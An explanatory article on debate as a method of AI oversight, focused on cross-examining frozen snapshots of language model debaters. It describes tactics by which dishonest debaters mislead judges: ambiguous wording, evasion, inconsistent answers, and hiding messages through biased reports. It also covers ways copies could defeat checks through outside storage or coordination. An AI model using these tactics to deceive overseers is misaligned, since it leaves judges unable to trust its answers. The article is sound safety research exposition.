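# Cross-examining a frozen copy of a language model debater

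## How questioning a frozen copy works, and what it is for

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. One proposed rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen anything said since then, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit.

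### Debate as a method of oversight

People train today's AI systems partly by judging their outputs, which becomes difficult once a system is as good as people at the task, or better. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe one proposed solution, debate, in which a second, equally capable system points out the flaws that a human supervisor would miss.

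Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads everything and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so a debater gains only what its opponent loses. After training, the system can answer directly, without a debate each time.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. It stays short because it follows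 a single line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as beaches and weather.

Experiments on whether the claim holds for real judges have had mixed results so far. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The researchers also tested AI models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance.

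The rules of a debate also matter a good deal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them before a weaker judge. Debate kept the judge reliable for longer than training without a critic did. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. Cross-examination is another rule, which deals with a different trick.

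(Some researchers also use the word "debate" for several models that discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two apart, and only debate before a judge is relevant here.)

### A statement with two meanings

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that in free-form debates the dishonest side dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the conversation away from its weak points. The team therefore structured the debates in rounds. Each debater supported their answer with a few smaller claims, the next round dealt with only one disputed claim, and this was repeated until a claim was small enough for the judge to settle.

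Once the debates had this structure, ambiguity became the main problem. A debater had 250 characters for its argument, too few for precise definitions, and often had to argue about concepts that the judge had never met. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to establish Y. It argues that X is true and implies Y, but it words X so that it has a weak reading, which is true but doesn't imply Y, and a strong reading, which implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the opponent says it meant the weak reading. If the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y, the opponent says it meant the strong one. Each reply sounds reasonable, and the judge, who concentrates on the final round, may never compare the two. This is close to what philosophers call the motte-and-bailey fallacy, and it came up in the team's physics debates over whether "the iceberg" included the air trapped inside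 it.

A judge cannot simply rule against ambiguous statements, because an honest debater will also make them in so little space. The honest debater can ask for clarification straight away. This is enough if a phrase has only two readings and the debater anticipates both, but not if it has more readings than the judge has time to read about.

Elizabeth Barnes, who did this work with Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, how the idea arose. She had wanted each debater to write down in advance every claim it would need, and then to argue only by reference to that list. This was hopeless because an opponent can push the argument in too many directions for any list to cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that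 lacks what the debater learns later. The debater then doesn't need to write a list, because the opponent can ask about the few points that turn out to matter.

Barnes also gave Filan a definition to go with the rule, under which a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked immediately after writing it.

### Counting the primes up to 20

In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims there are nine prime numbers up to 20. The honest debater correctly objects that there are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

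The dishonest debater now has to break its claim into parts, so it splits the range at 10. The upper half contains four primes, so to reach nine the debater must claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are actually four. The honest debater disputes that claim. The dishonest debater then splits the lower half at 5. There are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), so it needs two more, and it claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10".

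Irving and colleagues had used the same halving method to show how a debate could settle the number of primes in an enormous range. Their mathematical notation showed whether each endpoint belonged to the range. The English word "between" leaves this unclear, and the dishonest debater exploits the ambiguity.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | "There are two" | Do the two parts add up to the primes up to 10? |
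|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5, up to and including 10 | 7 | False | Yes |
| From 5, up to and including 10 | 5 and 7 | True | No, they count 5 twice |

Before objecting, the honest debater asks an earlier version of its opponent to define the phrase using <, > and =. In the example, the earlier version answers that it means above 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then objects to the count, because 7 is the only prime in that range, and the judge can settle the debate by checking five numbers. If the answer had been that the range starts at 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count and objected to the addition. Adding three and two to get the number of primes up to 10 would then count 5 twice.

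The timing matters because a debater that can see the attack can choose its definition to suit. It can safely say that the range includes 5 if the honest side has disputed the count, or that the range leaves 5 out if the honest side has disputed the addition. A copy saved before the dispute cannot tell which answer will be safe. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* restated the rule along these lines, with a copy of the debater saved whenever it makes a statement so that the opponent can question that copy later.

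The dishonest debater could answer differently on different occasions to avoid settling on a fixed meaning. The examiner (the debater who asks the questions) can then show the judge both answers. The team instructs the judge to assume that at least one debater is entirely honest, so a debater loses if there is convincing evidence that it lied. Evasion also weakens a debater's case, since it can hardly build on a claim after refusing to say whether the claim is true.

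Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule. Barnes and Christiano later described a trick that the rule does not address, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. Questioning a copy of the debater cannot reveal where the error is, because the debater does not know either. But the case for using the rule against ambiguity is strong, and in theory the rule also widens the range of problems that a debate can settle.

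### Why a model can be copied and a person cannot

The rule only works if we can return the debater to an earlier state, which is impossible with a person. Someone who has heard the rest of a debate cannot choose to forget it, so asking them to answer as they would have ten minutes ago relies on their good faith.

A language model is different because its output depends on two things. One is its weights, the numbers that training has set, which stay the same throughout a debate. The other is its context, which is all the text that the model receives before it writes: the instructions, the question and the debate so far. Commercial services work in this way. Anthropic describes its interface for Claude models as stateless by default, meaning that a developer's program sends the full conversation again with every request. (Anthropic also has a trial feature that stores the conversation on its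 own servers for a short time.)

To question an earlier version of a debater, then, a program does the following:

1. It saves the debater's context at the chosen moment. This saved context is the snapshot.
2. It adds the examiner's question to the end of the snapshot.
3. It runs the same model on the result. This new run is the questioned copy, and what it writes is the answer.

The questioned copy has the opponent's weights *w* and its context *c* at the chosen moment, but not the later content *d*, meaning everything said or decided since. It draws its answer to a question *q* from P(answer | *w*, *c*, *q*), the same distribution the opponent would have drawn from if asked at that moment. The opponent now draws from P(answer | *w*, *c*, *d*, *q*). Cross-examination removes *d*, provided that *q* does not bring it back in.

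"Frozen" describes the debater's context. Each question starts a fresh run from that context rather than resuming a paused one. The weights must also stay the same, because a laboratory that updated its model between the debate and the question would be questioning a slightly different debater.

A frozen copy can give different answers to the same question. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. Kenton and colleagues use sampling in two ways. They ask their judge for a verdict eight times on each debate and average the results, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. During training, they also hold the earlier turns of a debate fixed and sample several independent responses from that point.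 They do not use this for questioning, but it is technically the same operation as returning to a snapshot.

Asking the copy the same question repeatedly helps the examiner find contradictions. If the copy says 70% of the time that the range leaves out 5, and 30% of the time that it includes 5, asking ten separate times would produce both answers about 97% of the time. Repeated questioning can also hurt an honest debater. One that gives a consistent answer 95% of the time would still slip at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, and an examiner free to choose could show the judge only that slip. These rates are invented, and the consistency of real debaters would have to be measured.

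### Five decisions for anyone who builds it

The first decision is which moment to return to and what the saved context should contain. Barnes and colleagues copy the debater directly after it writes the passage in question. Before answering, many language models, including the debaters of Kenton and colleagues, now write reasoning that the opponent and the judge do not see. In the primes example, this reasoning might settle what "between" means or contain a plan to keep the meaning open.

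The frozen copy then needs to be isolated from later parts of the debate. The examiner has seen the whole debate, so the question itself can leak later content. For example, an examiner who asks "Does your range include 5, as your count requires?" tells the copy which answer is safe.

Questioning also takes computation, because a model that stores nothing between requests must process the whole saved context for each question. Ten questions about a 20,000-token context mean processing 200,000 tokens of context, unless the provider reuses stored computation (prefix caching).

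The number and length of questions are limited partly because of cost and partly for fairness. Barnes and colleagues allow 200 characters for each question, 200 for each answer, and a moderate number of attempts, such as ten.

Under the same rules, the examiner may choose which question and answer to show the judge as an exhibit, and the transcript names the debater being questioned. A judge who knows that the exhibit is the one odd answer out of ten has reason to treat it differently than if they had seen only that answer.

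## What the mathematical proofs require of the questioned copy

Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination lets debate settle harder problems, extending it from a class called PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. Their argument works only if the questioned copy meets certain conditions. Later authors have relaxed some of these conditions and added others.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If a debater proposes an answer and the judge only has to check it, the judge can settle the problems in NP. A large sudoku is an example, because checking a filled grid is much easier than filling one. Further exchanges between the debaters widen the range,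 and when the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues point out that a program could work out who wins any debate by trying every possible sequence of moves, using only enough memory for one transcript at a time. The transcript has to be short because the judge has to read it.

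NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long. For a question of 100 characters, it could have 2¹⁰⁰ characters, which is more than 10³⁰. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it includes much more.

Cross-examination lets debate exceed the PSPACE limit because a copy from the start of the debate gives the same answers however the debate continues. The opponent is therefore committed to an answer to every question the examiner might ask. A program that plays out one continuation at a time cannot check that these answers agree across continuations.

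The proofs do not show that a person could supervise a model on every problem in NEXP. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as analogies only and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to achieve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further and argues that research on supervising stronger systems should start from what models can learn.

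### A computation too long for the judge to follow

Barnes and colleagues explain the gain with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes its memory one small step at a time. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps. Its state, the whole content of its memory at one moment, is too long for the judge to read. A dishonest debater falsely claims that the machine ends in state C.

If the states were short, the honest debater could win by repeatedly halving the computation, as in the primes example. The dishonest debater would have to name the state halfway through, and the honest debater would then challenge a half that contained an error. They would repeat this until one step remained. A computation of about a billion steps needs only 30 halvings.

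With long states, the dishonest debater can only offer a vague description of the halfway state. In the first round, the honest debater can still find the false half. It works out which state follows from the start and which state would lead to C. These differ in at least one bit, so it asks for that bit and challenges whichever half the answer makes false. But after two rounds, the descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the start, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even if no reading fits both. In that case, no manageable number of ordinary questions will locate the error.

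Under cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent from the start of the game. It can ask for any bit of any state, such as bit 40 of the state at step 1,000. Suppose the copy gives one value for each bit more than half the time. These favoured values make up a table of the entire computation. Nobody writes the table down, but it stays fixed during the debate because the copy never receives later content. The argument then runs as follows:

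1. The table leads to the wrong final state, so at some point one state in it does not follow from the state before. The honest debater finds this point and steers every halving towards it.
2. The debate narrows to a single step of the machine. Only a few bits matter to one step, so the judge can read them.
3. If the dishonest debater gives these bits as they stand in the table, the judge can see that the step is wrong.
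4. If it changes a bit to make the step look right, it contradicts the table. The honest debater asks the early copy for that bit several times, gets a contradictory answer with high probability, and shows it to the judge.

An even split between 0 and 1 would not help the dishonest debater, because repeating a question would soon produce both answers. The same method works for a proof too long to write down. The debater who claims the proof exists can treat it as part of the machine's starting memory, and the early copy then answers questions about any character in it.

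Step 4 fails if the copy learns where the debate has narrowed. It could then give whichever bits make that step correct, and different bits when the examiner asked about another step. Without a fixed table, the error would have no fixed place.

Step 1 requires the examiner to know what is in the table without asking for every entry. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. The honest debater can therefore predict its opponent's answer, or the odds of each answer if the opponent is inconsistent.

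### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters cannot search a table with exponentially many entries. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study what debate can do when the honest debater has only polynomial time but the dishonest one may have unlimited time. They treat human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. They keep two competing debaters because the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful system fail when a computation includes such a black box.

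Under their Definition 5.2 of debate with cross-examination, both debaters and the judge may question independent copies of either debater, and these copies cannot communicate. The judge may also read only selected parts of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting the copies from a language model by running several instances of it, or by running the same one with earlier messages removed from its context. Removing every earlier message is not the same as returning to a snapshot. In the primes example, a copy without any of the earlier messages would not know that it had written "between 5 and 10".

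Theorem 5.3 covers any problem that a program can solve in *T* steps, with questions to the human of length *l*. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, and the judge's in proportion to *l* log *T*. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The protocol has three steps:

1. Debater A writes out a record of the whole computation.
2. Debater B names one place where it believes A made a mistake, and the earlier entries on which that place depends.
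3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the one step. A wins if it is correct, and B wins if it is not.

The proof in the appendix is short. If A is defending the right answer, it writes the true record, and every step passes. If A is defending a wrong answer, the record must contain at least one incorrect step, and B can find it by running the computation itself.

Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need a judge whose work grows with *S* log *T*, where *S* is the size of the program's memory and *T* is the number of steps it takes. For a program that takes a million steps, uses 100,000 bits of memory and asks the human 1,000-bit questions, cross-examination reduces the judge's work from about two million operations to about 20,000, ignoring constant factors.

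However, the three steps and the proof use only the second part of the definition, which lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript. They never involve questioning a copy. Once A has written its record and a program has saved it, A cannot change it. So for any argument short enough to write out in full, a developer could get the benefit of this theorem by saving the record to a file and letting the opponent point to one line. Frozen copies are useful where this would not work because the argument is too long to write out or its wording is ambiguous.

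Brown-Cohen and colleagues do question copies in a second protocol, which allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and A estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one of the studies. The debate must then label that study "flawed" with probability 0.75, without either side controlling the outcome. So A asks an independent copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks an independent copy of A for another. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no more than 0.75, the study counts as flawed.

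The sum is random as long as one of the two copies picks its number at random, without reference to the other. If a dishonest copy could see the honest copy's number, it could fix the outcome. For example, if the stated probability were 0.3 and the honest copy picked 0.8, the dishonest copy could pick 0.3. The sum of 1.1 would wrap around to 0.1, giving the dishonest side the draw it wanted.

Copies are not essential here either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of this proof that a computer can check, and in it they take the random numbers from an outside source. A program running a debate could do the same with an ordinary random-number generator.

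The protocol is also far from practical use. If B disputes A's estimate, the judge samples human opinion to see who is closer. With the paper's constants, settling one dispute would take about 20 million human judgements, even when the final answer is not very sensitive to small shifts in opinion.

### Rewinding a single system

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what a snapshot must do. In its setup, a judge checks one powerful system that may be dishonest, without a second debater, and can return the system to an earlier state and continue from there.

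The system first works out a long message, which it does not show to the judge, containing its claimed answers to all the black-box questions in a computation and an encoded record of the rest. To read each bit, the judge returns the system to the moment just after it finished the message and asks for that bit. If the judge asked for several bits in one conversation, the system could choose its second answer to suit the first question. Rewinding prevents this because the system has no record of earlier questions when it answers.

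The judge can check a random sample of the black-box answers instead of all of them because the method applies only to robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small share of those answers change. A false output therefore requires more than that share of the answers to be wrong, so the sample will probably include a wrong one. If the share is 1%, a sample of 300 would include a wrong answer about 95% of the time.

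Guan and colleagues tested this on computations with up to 67 million black-box questions, of which the judge typically needed about 76. But the black box was a small program that recognises handwritten digits, so the test measured efficiency, not how a language model behaves under rewinding.

The proofs' guarantee fails if the system has any storage outside the state that the judge restores. A language model that can write to a notes file would break this condition if the file survived the return to the snapshot. The restored state must also include the long message. If a language model works out its message in hidden reasoning and the snapshot omits that reasoning, each copy may come up with a different message.

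### Protocols that do without questioned copies

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that doesn't question copies. One debater breaks a problem into smaller claims, and the other only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The first debater must then pick an estimate and show that it is too high or too low. This method deals with long arguments that contain an error neither side can find. For example, a reviewer who can't locate a bug in some code can still give a low probability to claims that lack good tests.

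The protocol accepts only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the estimates, so it rejects some correct ones. An earlier version of the paper defined this requirement wrongly, and a later version corrected the error in the main theorem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists bringing cross-examination back into this protocol as an open problem.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies one model that defends a claim before a person who may make mistakes. The model sees every earlier question and can adapt to it, so the person chooses at random what to check. For example, an organiser might check one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule against fixed records. If the schedule has *J* requirements and breaks one, the organiser has at least a one in *J* chance of noticing, whatever the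 model writes. Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence under these rules. Cross-examination serves a different purpose, because no outside record exists of what a debater meant by an ambiguous phrase.

Some authors use "cross-examination" differently. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) has a "Cross-Examination Lemma", in which one debater carries out a computation and the other accepts it or points to an error. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, call a debater the cross-examiner if it accepts or disputes its opponent's claims. They use independent copies only in the random draw they take from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras.

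Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win honestly while passing on a hidden message. For example, it might correctly prove that a bridge is unsafe, but choose its evidence to hint that poor maintenance was the cause. In their model, the debater adds a tiny bias to every probability it reports. The bias barely affects its chance of winning, but the information it reveals builds up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the opponent challenge the average bias over recent rounds as well as each single report. The result matters for exhibits because an examiner who chooses between several truthful answers from a copy has a similar freedom, and no check on single answers would catch a message hidden in that choice.

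### Conditions that an implementation must meet or give up

| Condition | Barnes and colleagues: long computation | Brown-Cohen and colleagues: three-step protocol | Guan and colleagues: rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy has no later content | Required | No copy involved | Required |
| Copies cannot communicate | Required | No copy involved | Required, including through outside storage |
| One debater is honest | Required | Required | Not required |
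| The examiner can predict the opponent's answers | Required | Not required, but B must be able to redo the computation | Not required, as the judge samples at random |
| Computing power of the honest side | Unlimited | Close to that needed for the task | Close to that needed for the task |
| Limit on the problem | None within NEXP | A person could check the full written record | The output survives a small share of wrong answers |

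A developer can try to meet the conditions on later content and communication by asking each question in a separate run that starts from the same snapshot. Copies with the same weights will often give the same answer, but this does not violate the communication condition, because they agree without communicating.

It is harder to guarantee that the examiner can predict the copy's answers. Two debaters may run on the same model, but each has its own instructions and hidden reasoning, so one may not know what the other had in mind. In a short debate, only a few phrases will be in dispute, and the examiner can learn how the copy tends to answer by asking it a few questions. This stops working as the argument grows, because the examiner has to know which questions are worth asking.

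Language models plainly cannot meet the condition on computing power. Buhl and colleagues note that the NEXP result assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that it is still unclear whether debate works without such debaters. The result is therefore reason to expect cross-examination to help with ambiguity, but a developer can't use it to predict how much cross-examination will help a particular model.

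### A game that may never settle

Even if an implementation meets every condition, training may not lead to stable behaviour. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Barnes and colleagues suspect that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, because a debater must be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while agreeing with its other copies.

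They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Team-mates lose unless they choose the same move, and they have no secret way to agree on one. A team that always plays rock will lose to a team that always plays paper. If team-mates choose at random, they match only a third of the time, and a team that always plays rock will beat them in seven games out of nine. Whatever one team does, the other has a reply that wins more often than it loses, so no pair of strategies is stable.

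A dishonest debater faces the same difficulty when it uses an ambiguous phrase. It benefits if the examiner cannot predict which meaning it will choose, but all its copies have to choose the same one. An honest debater can give the true answer every time and loses nothing if the examiner predicts it.

In the three-step protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debater with the right answer has a strategy that always wins, so an equilibrium exists. The prover-estimator protocol avoids the question of whether an equilibrium exists by having one debater commit to a strategy before the other finds its best reply. Debate under the rules of Barnes and colleagues has neither safeguard, since an honest debater may fail to find the flaw in a long argument.

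During training, the debaters might therefore keep changing tactics in response to each other without becoming more honest. A developer could watch for this by saving the model at intervals and testing whether the latest version still beats the older ones.

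## Trials with human debaters, who cannot be copied

The proofs assume that a program can copy a debater at any moment. OpenAI's team could not copy people, but it used human debaters anyway because supervising a capable AI system resembles a problem that employers already face. Barnes and colleagues point out that if a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Trials with human experts might identify rules that also get honest answers from AI systems, and they can eliminate rules that probably would not.

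### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In each debate, one person argued honestly for the right answer, while another argued for a clearly worse answer and could mislead as much as they liked. Both debaters understood the subject, but the judge did not.

The questions came mainly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. It settled on physics because the puzzles involve concepts that confuse the judge, a difficulty that anyone supervising a very capable system would also face. Some puzzles proved unsuitable. Videos clearly show a slinky behaving in a surprising way, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing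 explanation. In other cases, the team tried to write the dishonest argument and found that it was quite reasonable.

At first, the team planned to have debaters take turns writing short statements, and to have workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. It gave up this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates still did not work reliably with clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spend about an hour on a question.

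The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, and for participants to feel that dishonesty was a real disadvantage. Members mostly tested new rules on each other, which was much quicker than collecting enough judgements for a statistical comparison.

### From evasion to cross-examination

The honest debaters had trouble getting clear answers from the dishonest ones. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own.

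Another tactic was to be the first to break the problem into parts, in a misleading way. Each claim the dishonest debater then made could be true, although together the claims led to the wrong answer. If this was persuasive, the honest debater spent the debate attacking that framework and never built a case. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time, and gave each a turn to build an argument and a turn to attack the other's.

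By the end of 2019, the team had worked out how a debate should move from one round to the next. Each debater makes two to four claims, objects to the other's claims, and concedes or challenges each objection to their own claims. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. The team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, to test the rules under bad conditions. A debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument.

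The only evidence that cross-examination helped in these human debates is the researchers' impression. Barnes and colleagues write that it "seems to help in practice" and seemed promising in several examples, but they do not give the number of debates or compare results with and without the rule. Barnes told Filan that saving copies of debaters had made the method "feel a lot more promising". She also said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which she described as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models. In at least one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, she played both sides. Playing both sides lets a debater predict every answer the opponent will give, as the proofs require, but it is a weak test of whether a determined opponent could get around the rule.

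Later researchers returned to the sort of comparison that the team had dropped. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common setup in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, and the researchers compare debate with another way of advising the judge. To measure the effect of the cross-examination rule, they would also need to compare debates on the same questions with and without it.

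The team planned a harder test. In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people who were very good at argument and deception and who believed a dishonest strategy ought to win. They would debate puzzles about physics and probability against trained honest debaters. Barnes offered the honest debaters $30 an hour. Judges would have five minutes to read the final round. If the rules withstood this test, the team would probably recruit more dishonest debaters or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

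In their December update, Barnes and Christiano thank several people for taking part in many debates but report no win rates. By then they were mostly concerned with arguments too long for either debater to check, a problem that cross-examination does not solve. They had also changed how they chose judges, because workers from the online recruitment service Positly had judged badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. New judges had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate puzzles would still be hard for them.

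### The iceberg's three cases

Barnes and colleagues' most fully worked example is an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. In this argument, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it.

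Suppose 900 kg of ice contains a 100-litre bubble below the waterline. The air weighs almost nothing, so the ice must push aside 900 litres of fresh water to float.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After water replaces the air |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 800 litres | 900 litres |
| Air | 100 litres | None |
| Total | 900 litres | 900 litres |

The displacement of the ice alone increases, but the water level depends on the total displacement, which stays the same. The dishonest debater needs the first row to defend the claim about displacement and the last row to defend the claim about the spill.

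The honest debater asks a copy from the moment of the original statement whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air or only the ice. There are three possible outcomes:

1. **The copy usually means only the ice.** The honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the next step, because water spills over only if the total increases.
2. **The copy usually means the ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink. It escapes.
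3. **The copy refuses to answer, or says that neither description is right.** The honest debater rephrases the question to meet the copy's objections. If the copy keeps evading, the honest debater shows the judge one of its answers as evidence of this.

Barnes and colleagues only say they hope that their approach to the third case will work. This case is the hardest because a copy that rejects both descriptions may be telling the truth. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could also refer to the effect of its weight, or to the air it pushes aside above the water. So a judge who treated every "neither" as evasion would sometimes punish an honest debater.

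The honest debater could instead try to explain the contradiction without a copy, by pointing out that the opponent has switched meanings. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not seem to work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly simple concepts for a judge.

### Going back when an answer is a surprise

The team proposed two substitutes for the copy in debates between people. The first relies on good faith. If a debater answers a cross-examination question in a way the examiner didn't expect, the two return to the round in which the debater made the statement being questioned. The debater confirms what they meant, and they replay the debate from there.

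Suppose the honest debater thinks "the iceberg" means only the ice, so they attack the step about the spill. Two rounds later, the opponent says the term included the air all along. The debaters go back to the earlier round, the opponent commits to including the air, and the honest debater attacks the claim about sinking instead.

Under this rule, the debater remembers the later content, and the examiner can use it too. Once a debate runs from start to finish without a return, both sides have correctly predicted every answer they used, so it is as if the debaters had committed to those answers in advance.

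However, a debater who expects to lose could keep giving surprising answers so that the debate never ends. Barnes and colleagues accepted that the game could take exponentially long if the debaters don't act in good faith. They wanted the debaters to talk enough beforehand that surprises would be rare.

### Teams of two

The second substitute uses a teammate who has not heard the later rounds. Suppose that Alice and Anna are playing against Bob and Ben. Anna and Ben leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. Alice and Bob can write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which both of them can see but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed an answer to suit the later debate, she can challenge him:

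1. Ben reads the debate and the notes up to the point that the question concerns, and answers it himself.
2. Anna reads the whole debate so far and both answers, without being told who wrote which.
3. Anna guesses which answer is Ben's. If she is right, her team wins the debate.

If Bob keeps to his notes, Ben's answer should look much like Bob's, and Anna can only guess. If Bob has changed his meaning, Anna should be right more than half the time. The game therefore rewards debaters who write clear notes.

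Barnes and colleagues wrote "We haven't tested this method" when they described it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed both substitutes again but reported no debate that had used either. They had also simplified the team game so that the teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the examiner's questions directly, and nobody has to guess who wrote what.

The same update describes another role in which a person is kept from seeing later content. The puzzles were sometimes ambiguous, so debaters could ask a "question-definer" what the wording meant. The definer saw only these questions, not the debate or the right answer. A person can fill this role because it doesn't require them to forget anything. The definer can explain the puzzle but doesn't know what a debater meant, so the role cannot replace cross-examination.

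### Loopholes in the team game

Readers of the original write-up soon found problems with the guessing version. The most serious was that a guess between two answers is right half the time. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could instead win 50% of the time by challenging an honest opponent. Making the challenger lose after a wrong guess doesn't help, because the debater was probably going to lose anyway. One reader called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

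If a challenge instead had no effect when the two answers matched, a debater could use it to pass information to a teammate. For example, if Alice has contradicted herself and wants Anna to support one of the two versions, she can challenge Bob on any pretext. Anna, who is supposed to know only the earlier rounds, then gets to read the whole debate. Limiting each debate to one challenge would create a different problem, because the dishonest team could use it early to keep the honest team from making one.

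One reader suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question. Bob answers it, Ben answers it from the notes, and Alice's team wins if they disagree. Alice then gains nothing by challenging a consistent pair. Anna can also stay out of the room, so Bob can challenge Alice later. But Alice could ask about something so obscure and irrelevant that an honest Bob and Ben might well disagree. If both in effect answered at random, they would disagree half the time, and challenging would be as good a gamble as before.

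Bob and Ben could also agree to always say yes. Another reader suggested flipping the question at random, so that one of them is asked whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. If both said yes, they would contradict each other. This fails if they can tell which version is flipped, and it limits Alice to questions that are easy to reverse. The reader who had proposed yes-or-no questions replied that Alice could word hers so that a "yes" helped her case, but admitted that something about it was still odd.

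Yes-or-no questions also catch less. In a game where one player thinks of a word and the other tries to guess it, the first player can keep switching to a new word that fits every answer so far. Asking Ben to find the word in Bob's notes would expose this, but a series of yes-or-no questions might not. With open questions, though, someone must again decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer, which was part of Anna's job.

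Finally, Ben might predict how the debate would go and choose the answer that Bob would later need. The reader who raised this problem preferred that Alice question Bob directly as soon as she suspected an ambiguity, even if she then had to drop one line of questioning and start another.

### What carries over to language models

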